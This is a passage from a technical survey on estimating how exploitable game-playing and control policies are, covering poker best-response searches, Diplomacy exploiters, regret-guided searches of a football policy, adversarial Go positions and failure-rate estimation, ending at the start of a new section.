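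The calculation also showed that exploitability measured in a simplified game can be misleading. The programs' developers couldn't solve the full game, so they solved a smaller version that merges similar hands, called an abstraction, and played its solution in the real game. As the solver ran, the strategy's exploitability within the abstraction kept falling, but its exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly. Someone who monitored only the abstract figure would have kept running the solver and made the program more exploitable. Measuring exploitability within the abstraction leaves out opponents who distinguish between merged hands.

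An exact figure assumes an opponent who knows the victim's whole strategy in advance. Johanson and colleagues think it unlikely that an adversary without that knowledge could win 135 mbb from the best program. Of the two parts of vulnerability, the calculation measures only the size of the worst loss, not how hard it would be for an opponent to inflict.

### Looking one action ahead

For no-limit hold'em, Lisý and Bowling wrote local best response, an opponent that works out each action as it plays instead of solving the game tree. Given its own cards, it starts each hand by assuming that the victim is equally likely to hold any two of the remaining cards.

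After every action by the victim, local best response updates these probabilities. It looks up how often the victim would take that action with each possible hand, multiplies the hand's current probability by that frequency, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the victim would raise 90% of the time with a pair of aces and 10% of the time with a weak hand, a raise multiplies the odds of aces against the weak hand by nine. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the exact probabilities because the tester has the victim's actual strategy.

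When its own turn comes, local best response considers folding, calling and a list of bets. It assumes that after its action both sides will check or call until the end, except that the victim may fold immediately in reply. Let $P$ be the pot and $c$ the number of chips needed to call. Let $w$ be the probability of winning if there is no further betting, which the program finds by dealing out every possible set of remaining shared cards. Folding counts as 0, and calling is worth

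$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c$$

For a bet of $a$ chips, let $f$ be the probability that the victim folds, and $w'$ the probability of beating the hands with which it would stay in. The bet is worth

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\,[\,w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\,]$$

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is nothing to call, and $w$ is 0.4. Checking is worth 4 chips. Suppose also that the victim would fold to a bet of 10 chips 60% of the time, and that the chance of winning against the hands it doesn't fold is 0.25. The bet is then worth 6 + 0.4 × (5 − 7.5) = 5 chips, so local best response bets, mostly because the victim folds too often.

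The assumption about the rest of the hand is false, since the victim does go on betting. The lower bound still holds, because the estimate is the average amount local best response wins over many hands of legal poker against the victim. A poor assumption only makes local best response play worse, so the bound may be far too low.

### How much the settings matter

Lisý and Bowling first tried local best response on victims that ignore their cards. The table gives its average winnings in whole big blinds per hand. "From the third round" means that it only checked or called before that round.

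| Actions allowed to local best response | Victim always calls | Victim calls half the time, else raises at random | Victim picks a random legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, from the first round | 0 | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Fold or call, from the third round | 0 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, from the first round | 34.0 | 23.1 | 39.1 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, from the third round | 49.0 | 24.4 | 80.7 |

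The best response to a player who always calls is to wait until all the cards are on the table, then bet everything with any hand that is more likely than not to win. Such a hand comes up half the time and wins three times in four, so with 200 big blinds at stake, the average gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds. Local best response wins only 34 when it can bet from the start, because it goes all in as soon as it is a slight favourite instead of waiting to see more cards. When it can only fold or call, it wins nothing, even against a player this weak.

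The best setting depends on the victim. When local best response can only fold or call, waiting until the third round more than doubles its winnings against the half-raising player but cuts them from 15.7 to 2.2 against the random player. Since every setting gives a valid lower bound, a tester can try several, pick the one with the highest winnings, and rerun it on fresh hands to get the final bound.

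### Results against competition programs

Lisý and Bowling then tested strong programs from the same annual competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. They also tested a program that distinguishes every hand but plans for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all in. The figures are in mbb per hand, and a player who always folds would lose 750.

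| Victim | Fold or call only, from the first round | 56 bet sizes, from the first round | 56 bet sizes, from the third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Program that distinguishes every hand | −424 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

With suitable settings, local best response won more than 3,000 mbb a hand from each of the four competition programs, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Yet the best three programs of 2016 had won or lost less than 24 mbb a hand against each other. Each had solved an abstraction of the game, so they probably shared the weaknesses this causes and had no means of exploiting them.

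The settings again make a large difference. With 56 bet sizes available from the first round, local best response won only 619 mbb from Hyperborean 2013, which would suggest a program slightly better than one that always folds. Waiting until the third round to use those bet sizes raised the figure eightfold. Local best response even did better against both versions of Hyperborean with no bets than with 56 sizes from the start. A true best responder would ignore extra options that didn't help it, but local best response is greedy, so it takes a small profit early and forgoes a larger one later.

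Restricting the bets also helped Lisý and Bowling locate the fault. Against Hyperborean 2014, local best response won 3,852 mbb using only pot-sized and all-in bets from the third round on. The program's abstraction included those bets, so unfamiliar bet sizes can't explain the loss, and most of it must come from merging hands. To separate the causes this way with trained adversaries, a tester would have to train several with different restrictions.

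When Lisý and Bowling tested the program that distinguishes every hand, they first limited local best response to the four actions the program was designed for, and local best response lost 536 mbb a hand. They also computed an exact best response within the same four actions, which won 90. The program therefore had a weakness that local best response missed because it looks only one action ahead. The program also had to treat any other bet as if it were one of its four actions. Local best response won 2,403 once it could use more bet sizes, and 1,849 with only a short list of additional bets. A tester who used only the program's own bet sizes would have missed this weakness, which was by far its worst.

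For each bet it considers, the test needs the probability that the victim would fold each hand it could hold. Evaluating one round of play therefore takes up to $1{,}326n + 1$ times as long as playing it normally, where $n$ is the number of bet sizes. With 56 sizes, a thousand rounds took up to eight hours, and Lisý and Bowling ran many such batches in parallel. This is slow for a test that trains nothing, but manageable. The multiplier falls to about $n + 1$ if the victim calculates its strategy during play, because such programs compute the probabilities for all their possible hands at once.

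### Sampling the victim's replies

Local best response checks every option, which is impossible in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write down orders for all their armies and fleets and then reveal them at the same time. Each turn has between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ legal combinations of orders. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, trained agents for the version without negotiation and tested them by having one exploiter play against six copies of the victim. An exploiter that played no better than its victim would score about one in seven, or 14%.

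Each turn, the exploiter samples a few sets of orders from the victim's policy as guesses at what the six copies will do. It then samples a few hundred candidate orders for itself, simulates every candidate against every guess, and scores the resulting positions with a neural network. It plays the candidate with the highest average score. Like local best response, it looks one turn ahead and uses a rough estimate of how the game will go after that.

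Anthony and colleagues used this procedure in two ways. The few-shot exploiter draws candidates from a policy that imitates human players and judges positions with a network trained separately from the victim. It uses the victim only to guess its moves. The stronger version also draws candidates from the victim's policy, and it judges positions with the victim's value network. Neither version requires training anything new against the victim.

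The results for one of their agents show how much this matters. The figures are percentage points above an equal share of one seventh.

| Exploiter | 1 sampled guess | 2 guesses | 4 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 0.8 | 6.3 | 12.9 |
| Stronger version | 16.0 | 25.1 | 34.1 |

With one guess, the few-shot exploiter had no measurable advantage. With four guesses, the stronger version scored about 48%, more than three times an equal share. Scores in both rows are still rising at four guesses, so a worst-case opponent would probably score higher than any figure here.

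The two measures also followed different trends during training. The few-shot exploiter won less, but the strongest exploit that Anthony and colleagues could find hardly changed. A developer who tracked only the few-shot figure would have concluded that the agent was becoming safer. That figure may still be useful if the likely opponents are people with a few games' experience.

A low score can also mislead because Diplomacy has more than two players. Anthony and colleagues point out that six agents could all play moves fixed in advance and unite against anyone who deviates. The exploiter would then do badly even if the agents were weak players.

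The method also depends on its value network. Anthony and colleagues found that a value network trained on human games led to weak exploits of the policy that imitates humans, and they used one from a reinforcement learning run instead. A tester without a good value network for the game might therefore find few weaknesses, even in a very vulnerable victim.

### Training the judgement as well

Timbers and colleagues thought local best response was hard to use outside poker because it relies on poker knowledge and its results are sensitive to the settings. Their learned version also infers what the victim is likely to hold, then searches ahead using the frozen victim's replies. It is still a trained adversary, but it has far more information about its victim than the humanoid adversaries had.

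Learning a best response makes no sense where it can be calculated exactly. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues report that the exact calculation took 30 microseconds and the learned method took 150 seconds, five million times as long. In chess and Go, exact calculation is infeasible, and the learned method took a day.

They also compared the learned response with local best response on a few simple hold'em strategies, and each method missed weaknesses that the other found. The paper's text calls the game no-limit, but the caption to the results says limit, and the numbers support the caption. The reported NashConv is 1.50 big blinds for always folding and 2.33 for always calling, twice the exact values of 0.750 and 1.163 that Johanson and colleagues calculated for limit hold'em. In the no-limit game above, with 200 big blinds at stake, always calling would have a NashConv of about 100.

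It's surprising that a learned opponent misses weaknesses in such crude victims when a one-action search finds them. A plausible explanation is that the two methods fail for different reasons. Local best response can't plan for a profit that takes several rounds to collect, and a learner may never come across the right play during training. So it makes sense to run the search even when training an adversary is feasible, and to use the higher of the two lower bounds.

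### Access to the victim

These methods save training by using more information about the victim.

| Method | What it needs from the victim | What else it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | Action probabilities at every decision point | Complete rules and a small enough game | Exact exploitability |
| Local best response | Action probabilities for every hand the victim might hold, in situations that arise | Rules and a quick way to judge positions | Lower bound |
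| Few-shot exploiter | Sampled moves in situations that arise | A simulator, a source of candidate moves and a value network | Lower bound |
| Learned best response of Timbers and colleagues | Action probabilities, to infer hidden information | A simulator and training | Lower bound |
| Humanoid adversary of Gleave's group | Its behaviour during play | A simulator and training | Lower bound |

The humanoid adversary needed the least from its victim, whereas local best response requires knowing what the victim would have done with cards it doesn't hold. A developer can find this out for their own policy, but an outside auditor who can only play against it cannot. If the policy returns sampled actions without their probabilities, Lisý and Bowling suggest estimating the probabilities by querying the same situation many times. The result is still a valid lower bound as long as the victim draws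 its actual move separately from those queries.

Search also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state to try a different move, which is easy in a board game and impossible with a physical robot. The simulated humanoids allow this, but each action lasts a fraction of a second, and no single action by the blocker makes the runner fall. A short search would therefore need a value network that can detect when the runner is starting to lose its balance. The obvious candidate is the value network from the runner's own training, but it was trained on games against standing blockers, so it might rate the prone blocker's position as harmless.

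## Can searching for the policy's mistakes show where it is exploitable?

A short search only finds mistakes a move or so ahead of the current position. A tester with a simulator can instead set up a state from the middle of a game, let the victim play on from there, and measure its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy would have done. Repeating this for thousands of states shows where the victim plays badly. The tester doesn't have to train an opponent, because the search is over states.

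But an opponent profits from a mistake only if it can get the victim from the normal start of the game to the state where the mistake happens, so knowing where the mistakes are isn't enough to estimate exploitability.

### Why self-play leaves weak regions

AlphaZero learns by playing itself from the opening position, and most of the randomness in its play comes in the first few moves of each game. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) argue in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that this gives it too little experience of positions late in the game. Their variant, Go-Exploit, starts many of its training games from positions stored during earlier games or searches. It visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero overall, especially late in the game. In Connect Four, the curve showing how many distinct positions AlphaZero visited at each depth bends downwards at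 move 10, where AlphaZero stops sampling its moves.

AlphaZero also predicted game results less accurately. On positions that came up during search in 9×9 Go, its mean squared error was 0.244, compared with 0.165 to 0.179 for four versions of Go-Exploit. Unfamiliar positions may explain only part of this gap, because Go-Exploit's training games are shorter, so it finished about twice as many and had more results to learn from.

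Longer training makes weak positions rarer but doesn't remove them. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) score a position by how far the program's evaluations over the rest of the game differ from the final result. They also call this score regret, though it involves no second policy. Most positions score close to zero and a few score high. They took a strong 9×9 Go network that won 69.3% of games against a KataGo network of the same size, and trained it further. Training from stored positions picked at random left the win rate at 69.2%, while concentrating on the high-scoring ones raised it to 78.2%. The strong network still had weaknesses worth fixing, but random sampling rarely hit them, and a tester who probes random states has the same problem.

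### Mapping the mistakes of a football policy

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, a guided search for such states, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They applied it to TiZero, a policy for simulated eleven-a-side football that had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and beaten earlier methods by a wide margin.

A starting situation, or level, consists of the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Nobody knows the best possible play from a given level, so MADRID compares TiZero with reference policies. Samvelyan and colleagues used 48 checkpoints from TiZero's own training and three scripted bots of different strengths. For a level $\theta$, a reference $\rho$ and the victim $\pi$, the estimated regret is

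$$\hat{R}(\theta) = V^\theta(\rho,\pi) - V^\theta(\pi,\pi)$$

$V^\theta(A,B)$ is the average result for side A, which gets 1 for scoring the first goal, −1 for conceding it and 0 if nobody scores. If the reference scores in three of four attempts against TiZero and the fourth ends without a goal, its average is 0.75. If TiZero then plays the same side and scores once and concedes once in four attempts, its average is 0, and the regret is 0.75. Subtracting TiZero's own result prevents a level from having high regret just because it is easy for side A. If the ball starts on the goal line, for example, both the reference and TiZero score, and the regret is zero.

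MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, and keeps a separate grid for each reference policy. This archive starts with random levels, and then the search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored level together with its reference policy.
2. Mutate the level by adding random noise to the positions of the ball and the players.
3. Estimate the regret from episodes of 128 time steps (a full match has 3,000), averaging over four repetitions.
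4. Look up the cell for the new ball position, and store the new level if the cell is empty or holds a level with lower regret.

This search method, MAP-Elites, prevents one severe mistake from filling the archive. It also keeps levels where the policy's mistakes are moderate but may become severe after a few more mutations of the level.

On purely random levels, the average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is better than all the references, so testing only on those levels would have revealed no problem. In about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference outperformed TiZero, and the references scored against it about 70% of the time. Later checkpoints exposed larger regrets than early ones, and the scripted bots did about as well as checkpoints from the middle of training. A developer who has kept the checkpoints from a training run therefore already has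 usable references.

The regret figures are probably somewhat too high because the archive keeps the highest of many noisy estimates, much as picking the worst result from a noisy cross-play table exaggerates vulnerability. Suppose that in every level belonging to some cell, the reference and TiZero each score half the time and never concede, so the true regret is zero. With four repetitions each, the estimate is typically off by about 0.35. The search ran for 5,000 iterations, or about 31 per cell, and the highest of 31 such estimates averages about 0.7. Noise can't explain everything, since MADRID still overtook an archive filled only with fresh random levels, which has the same bias. The remedy is again to replay the archived levels on fresh episodes. It may also help to raise the threshold for each cell gradually instead of jumping to the highest value seen. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action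 Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) does this with failure rates when searching for surroundings in which robot policies fail.

Samvelyan and colleagues also watched the worst levels and described eleven kinds of mistake. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick, while the reference policies kept the ball and scored. In some levels, its players shot at their own goal for no apparent reason. TiZero also sprinted constantly, which spoiled its shots and made it poor at stopping slow attackers. In one level, an opponent walked past three defenders and scored.

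The search took a lot of computing. A run lasted about eight and a half days on one graphics processor and ten processor cores. If each reference needs its own run, as the paper's description suggests, covering all 51 once takes about 430 days of graphics processor time. Samvelyan and colleagues call MADRID fast in comparison with attacks that train an adversary with tree search, but training a humanoid adversary took a tiny fraction of this computing. The extra computing gives the tester a list of specific faults to fix. Using only the last few checkpoints as references would reduce the computing a lot and probably still find the largest regrets.

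### Positions that mislead Go programs

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made much smaller changes to Go positions. They took a position from a real game, added one or two stones that make no difference, and checked whether a program that had played correctly before now chose a losing move. When they added two stones, one was black and one was white. The stones had to lie inside territory that one side already controlled, and the player to move had to stay the same.

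Somebody has to confirm that the stones are meaningless and that the new move is bad. For this, Lan and colleagues used an examiner, a version of KataGo that runs 800 simulations (steps of its search) for each position. An altered position counts as a success only if the examiner agrees that

- the chance of winning has changed by at most 0.1,
- each added stone is worth no more than passing, again to within 0.1,
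- the original move is still good, and
- the program's new move throws away at least 0.5 of the chance of winning (0.7 in a stricter version).

KataGo, the examiner, was also one of the programs under test, so it could have the same weakness it was supposed to detect. Lan and colleagues therefore gave it the best move from the original position as a hint.

An average game offers about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the examiner to check. When the search is for misjudged winners rather than bad moves, it can rule out over 99% of them with simple arithmetic. Suppose the examiner rates the original position at 0.8. It must then rate the altered one between 0.7 and 0.9, so a program that is wrong by 0.5 must give a rating at least 0.4 away from 0.8. If the program's rating is closer than that, the search can skip the examiner. With this and a few other shortcuts, the search was usually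 more than 100 times faster than checking every position.

The table gives results for KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Each figure is the share of games with at least one altered position where KataGo chose a losing move.

| Simulations per move | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
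| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A little search didn't help, and 50 simulations still left errors in 13 of the 19 games. In a larger set, the networks of KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI failed in 92% to 97% of games when run without search.

These percentages make mistakes seem more common than they are, because one bad position anywhere in a game counts as a success. The search tried an average of about 18,000 altered positions per game against KataGo's network alone and about 90,000 against the version with 50 simulations, so mistakes are very rare per position even though the search finds them in many games. They do seem to be real mistakes. Three amateur players looked at 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could confirm every bad move by a network on its own, but only 70% of those by programs that search, whose errors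 are subtler.

The results also depend on which games the positions come from. When Lan and colleagues used games between KataGo and a much weaker version of itself, the one-stone attack on KataGo's move choices failed in all 20 games. They suggest that in a lopsided game the winner is too obvious for a program to get wrong. A tester who starts from the victim's easy wins may therefore find no mistakes and overestimate the policy's robustness.

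### Checking a victim that nobody can examine

KataGo could be used to check the programs under test because it had far more search available than they did. If the victim already uses as much search as the available compute allows, there may be no stronger player to check it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) avoid the need for a stronger player in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* by checking whether a program's evaluations are consistent with each other. For example, in a chess position without pawns or castling, rotating the board can't change who is winning. If the program rates the original and rotated positions very differently, at least one rating is wrong.

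Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). They compared the ratings of 200,000 positions with those of their rotated or mirrored versions, and the two ratings differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. Another check compares a position's rating before and after the move Leela recommends. The two ratings should be about the same, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the recommended move.

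More search again helped only slowly, with eight times as much search reducing the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new positions from the most inconsistent ones found so far, found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. Consistency checks can't detect a program that is wrong in a consistent way, and Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no violations doesn't mean there are no bugs.

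### What counts as a different mistake

A search that finds many failures may be finding the same one repeatedly. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in tasks with one agent and no opponent. It also uses MAP-Elites, but sorts the archive by what the policy does rather than by where it starts. For a policy that lands a spacecraft, the cells correspond to where the craft first touches the ground and how fast it is falling at that moment. The search looks for starting conditions that lead to a low total reward.

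With 5,000 tests per method, MAP-Elites found up to three times as many failures as random testing in the landing task, about 30% more for a two-legged walker, and at most 12% more in a taxi game. Novelty Search, which looks for new behaviour and ignores the reward, found 56% more than random testing for the walker but 23% fewer in the taxi game. In the landing task, MAP-Elites also found almost three times as many kinds of faulty landing as random testing, but the final states of those landings were closer together. Mazouni and colleagues think that the spacecraft touched down in many different ways and then crashed into the same edge of the landscape, and a tester could count this as one fault or many, depending on what they want to fix.

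*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) reports that in driving tasks, searching for failures that are both likely and varied found up to 83% more distinct failures than searching for likely ones alone. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) plots failures in three simple control tasks and finds them in compact blocks, which look similar for policies from different training algorithms. The blocks make failures easier to find, since one failure suggests where to look for the next. But if policies from every algorithm fail in the same place, that place may simply be hard, which is a reason to measure regret against a reference instead of counting failures.

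A longer list of faults also doesn't mean a higher exploitability. An opponent needs only one fault, provided that it can reach it.

### From a weak region to an exploit

In a game like chess, where players take turns and nothing is hidden, every position has a value, the result that perfect play by both sides would give. A perfect move leaves the value unchanged, a mistake by the victim lowers it from the victim's point of view, and a mistake by the opponent raises it. Adding up these changes over a whole game gives

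$$v^* - v(\pi,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}[\text{total lost by the victim's mistakes}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{total lost by the opponent's mistakes}]$$

Suppose the victim makes serious mistakes in only one region. Let $p$ be the chance that the opponent gets it there, $g$ the average amount the victim then loses, and $c$ the average amount the opponent gives up by steering towards the region instead of playing its best moves. The opponent's gain is roughly

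$$pg - c$$

With $g = 0.9$ and $c = 0.02$, an opponent who reaches the region in 5% of games gains 0.045 − 0.02 = 0.025 a game. One who reaches it in 90% of games gains 0.81 − 0.02 = 0.79, and one who reaches it in about 2% gains almost nothing. The map from probing is the same in all three cases, because it contains $g$ but not $p$ or $c$.

Some of the mistakes a search finds would not help an opponent. When TiZero passes to an offside teammate, it wastes a chance to score, but an opponent would have to give TiZero that chance first. Even if TiZero always wasted it, the opponent would only get back what it had given away. An own goal from an even position does help the opponent, which gives up nothing to get it. TiZero's trouble with slow attackers looks more dangerous still, since any opponent with the ball can slow down. MADRID's regret score doesn't separate the mistakes an opponent can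 exploit from the ones it can't. The reference policy may have scored because it took a chance that TiZero would have wasted, or because TiZero defends badly against something it never does itself, and only the second gives an opponent a weakness to exploit.

Lan and colleagues say that they could not systematically guide the programs into the positions they had found. The way they construct the positions suggests why. They extend the game record by one move for each player, and in the one-stone version one of the two moves is a pass. To reach the position by that route, the victim has to pass or play a pointless stone when it has a good move available, and an opponent can't make it do that.

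The error may disappear if the same stones were played earlier in the game, even though the resulting board is the same. Lan and colleagues found that the networks rely too heavily on the most recent move. In one example, KataGo's network finds the right reply without search if the move record ends with an ordinary move. Averaging the network's answer with its answer for the same moves in a different order cut the success rate of the one-stone attack from 84% to 58%. So at least some of these mistakes depend on sequences of moves that would hardly ever occur in a game.

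Lan and colleagues propose reaching such positions by training an agent against the particular program, which is how others later found the cyclic attack on KataGo.

### Estimating whether an opponent can get there

The easiest check is to count how often ordinary games enter the weak region. If none of 1,000 games does, the rate against ordinary opponents is probably below 0.3%. That doesn't limit how often an adversary could reach the region on purpose, which is what matters for estimating vulnerability.

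Choosing starting states that are more likely to occur in real play also helps. MADRID places players at arbitrary coordinates, so some of its levels may never arise in a match. The chess positions for the recommended-move check came from real games, so at least one pair of players reached them, but a tester still has to find out whether the victim would.

A tester can also search for a path. Engineers who test self-driving cars use adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most probable way for a system to fail. In the version in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), the tester chooses an initial state and a set $E$ of failures, such as collisions, and solves

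$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E$$

where the $s_i$ are states and the $a_i$ are the tester's actions, for example the movements of a pedestrian.

To adapt this to a game, let $E$ be the weak region from the map and let the actions be the opponent's moves. Only the victim's replies and chance events should count towards a path's probability, because an opponent can choose an odd move whenever it likes, whereas a pedestrian is unlikely to swerve wildly. If a path needs three replies that the victim gives with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the opponent can reach the region in at least 36% of games. If the victim always answers the same way and the game has no chance events, the opponent can repeat a successful path in every game.

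Finding a path to failure can be difficult because, as *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out, the search may get no useful signal until it reaches a failure. Rewarding likely actions can make this worse, because the search may learn to take only those actions and never find a failure. The paper uses Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores promising states and returns to them to explore further. In a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian, Go-Explore found failures in scenarios that other reinforcement learning techniques could not solve, without hints such as the distance between the car and the pedestrian. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists tree search and deep reinforcement learning as alternatives. Of these, only tree search does not require training an adversary.

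Working backwards may be easier. The tester takes a game that passed close to the weak region, starts a few moves earlier, and uses tree search to see whether an opponent can force the victim into the region. If so, they move the start back a few more moves and search again. Each success extends the path towards the opening, and the point where the search starts to fail gives a rough idea of how hard the region is to reach.

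Once the tester has a complete path from the opening to the region, there is no need to estimate $p$, $g$ and $c$ separately. The steering moves, followed by whichever reference did well in the region, make up a complete opponent. Playing it against the victim from the normal start gives a lower bound on exploitability that already includes any loss from steering. Failing to find a path doesn't show that the region is unreachable.

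### Exploits that no single state reveals

Probing can also miss a policy that is badly exploitable, because the victim's total loss can build up from many small mistakes over a game. If an opponent can make the victim lose 0.005 on each of 100 moves, and gives up nothing itself, it gains 0.5 a game, yet no single position would stand out on the map. MADRID plays four games from each position. When results are wins and losses, even 160,000 games from one position leave a margin of error of about 0.005, as large as the loss itself.

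MADRID's episodes last only 128 steps, about 4% of a match, so a plan that takes longer to produce a goal earns no regret. TiZero's network also has a memory of earlier play, and placing the players on the pitch doesn't recreate what that memory would contain after an hour of misleading play. MADRID would therefore miss weaknesses that depend on a long build-up, and some of the mistakes it did find might not occur in a match that had developed normally.

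The choice of references matters for the same reason as the choice of opponents in cross-play. TiZero's checkpoints and the scripted bots all try to play football. In You Shall Not Pass, ordinary blockers would not lie down, so a map made with them as references could show no mistakes wherever the runner starts.

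## Can failure rates be predicted from ordinary or weaker play?

Even without searching for weak states, a tester can count how often the victim loses ordinary games. A strong victim may not lose any, but the count still puts an upper limit on its failure rate.

### What a clean record is worth

If the victim loses each game with probability $p$, its chance of playing $N$ games without a loss is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$ when $p$ is small. This chance falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3. After $N$ games without a loss, the tester can therefore use $3/N$ as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, because a victim with a higher rate would lose at least once in over 95% of such tests. For example, 3,000 games without a loss give a limit of 0.1%.

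The limit applies only to the mix of opponents in the test, and it assumes that the games are independent. If both players are deterministic and the game has no chance events, 3,000 games between them will be identical and count as only one.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a lot of testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. By the $3/N$ rule, the company would need 300 million miles without a crash to show that its crash rate is below one per 100 million miles. Testing can be too slow even in simulation. One of their simulated humanoids had trained for about 300,000 episodes and fell once in 110,000. A tester would need to run about 330,000 random episodes, more than it was trained on, for a 95% chance of seeing it fall.

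### Learning from weaker versions

Testing the victim mostly in difficult conditions would be more efficient, but a tester who has seen almost no failures doesn't know which conditions are difficult. Uesato's group learned this without training an opponent, by using earlier versions of the victim, which failed much more often. They trained a network on records from the victim's own training to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the victim was adding to its actions.

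They tried the method on two single-agent tasks. In one, a simulated car drives on a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the victim only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new draws until the victim failed.

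| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two give the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three. For the humanoid, random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a failure, while the predictor took 76 minutes, including 70 minutes of training.

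Estimating a failure rate from deliberately difficult tests requires a correction called importance sampling. Suppose one pose in 1,000 is awkward, and the humanoid falls from 1% of awkward poses and never from the others. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000. If half of the tests use awkward poses, those poses appear 500 times too often, so each fall should count as 1/500 of a fall. In 10,000 tests, the tester would expect 50 falls, which count as 0.1 of a fall and give the true rate of one in 100,000.

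The corrected estimate is unbiased even with a poor predictor, as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being tested. But it may be very noisy. If the predictor rates a dangerous pose as safe, most sets of tests will miss that pose and give too low a rate, while an occasional set will include it and give one that is far too high. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, so the predictor can't have missed much in these two tasks.

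The method assumes that weaker versions fail in related ways. The predicted overall level of risk can be wrong, because halving every prediction wouldn't change which conditions the tester runs or in what proportions. But the predictor can't learn about a kind of failure that never appeared in training. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, early versions of the runner presumably fell often, but against blockers that were trying to stand up, so records of those games would contain little or nothing about a blocker lying on the ground.

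### Scoring strategies from logged games

Sometimes a developer has records of many games but can't run new ones. *ELA* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2024) estimates from such logs how exploitable each player's strategy is, even when the logs don't identify the players.

First, a network learns to predict the moves in each recorded game. It gives each player's side of the game its own list of numbers, which training adjusts to improve the predictions, so similar styles of play should end up with similar numbers. A second network then uses these numbers to predict how much a strategy loses, on average, when it loses. Lei and colleagues call this the exploited level:

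$$EL(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[-v(\pi,\sigma) \mid v(\pi,\sigma) \le 0\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ ranges over the opponents in the logs.

A rock-paper-scissors example shows why an average loss might track the worst loss. If a player chooses paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, an opponent who plays scissors with frequency $s$ gains $s - 1/3$ a game on average. The best response is to always play scissors, so the exploitability is 2/3. If the logged opponents are spread evenly over all possible mixes of moves, the ones who beat this player gain 2/9 on average, which is a third of the exploitability. (The paper gives 1/6 because it divides the exploitability by $n+1$ for a game with $n$ moves, but averaging the gains directly gives a divisor of $n$.) The ratio is the same for every player whom only one of the three pure strategies can beat, so ranking such players by exploited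 level also ranks them by exploitability.

The result depends on which opponents are in the logs. If none of them plays scissors more than a third of the time, the player doesn't lose to any of them on average and looks unexploitable. Lei and colleagues note that the largest loss among similar strategies approximates exploitability only if one of the opponents is close to the best response. They use the average loss because it is more stable than the maximum, but averaging can't correct for an opponent missing from the logs.

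The estimator was tested on rock-paper-scissors, Pong and limit hold'em. In plots, the scores broadly matched the players' known strengths, and policies trained only on games with low scores were harder to exploit. But their exploitability was measured only against the players who had produced the logs, so the test couldn't reveal weaknesses that none of those players attacked. The paper also doesn't report how far the scores were from exact exploitability.

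*Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Abe and Kaneko, 2020) estimates exploitability from games that other policies played and proves bounds on the error. If a line of play is missing from the data, however, no estimator can recover its result without assumptions about it.

### Predicting a robot's failures from edited photographs

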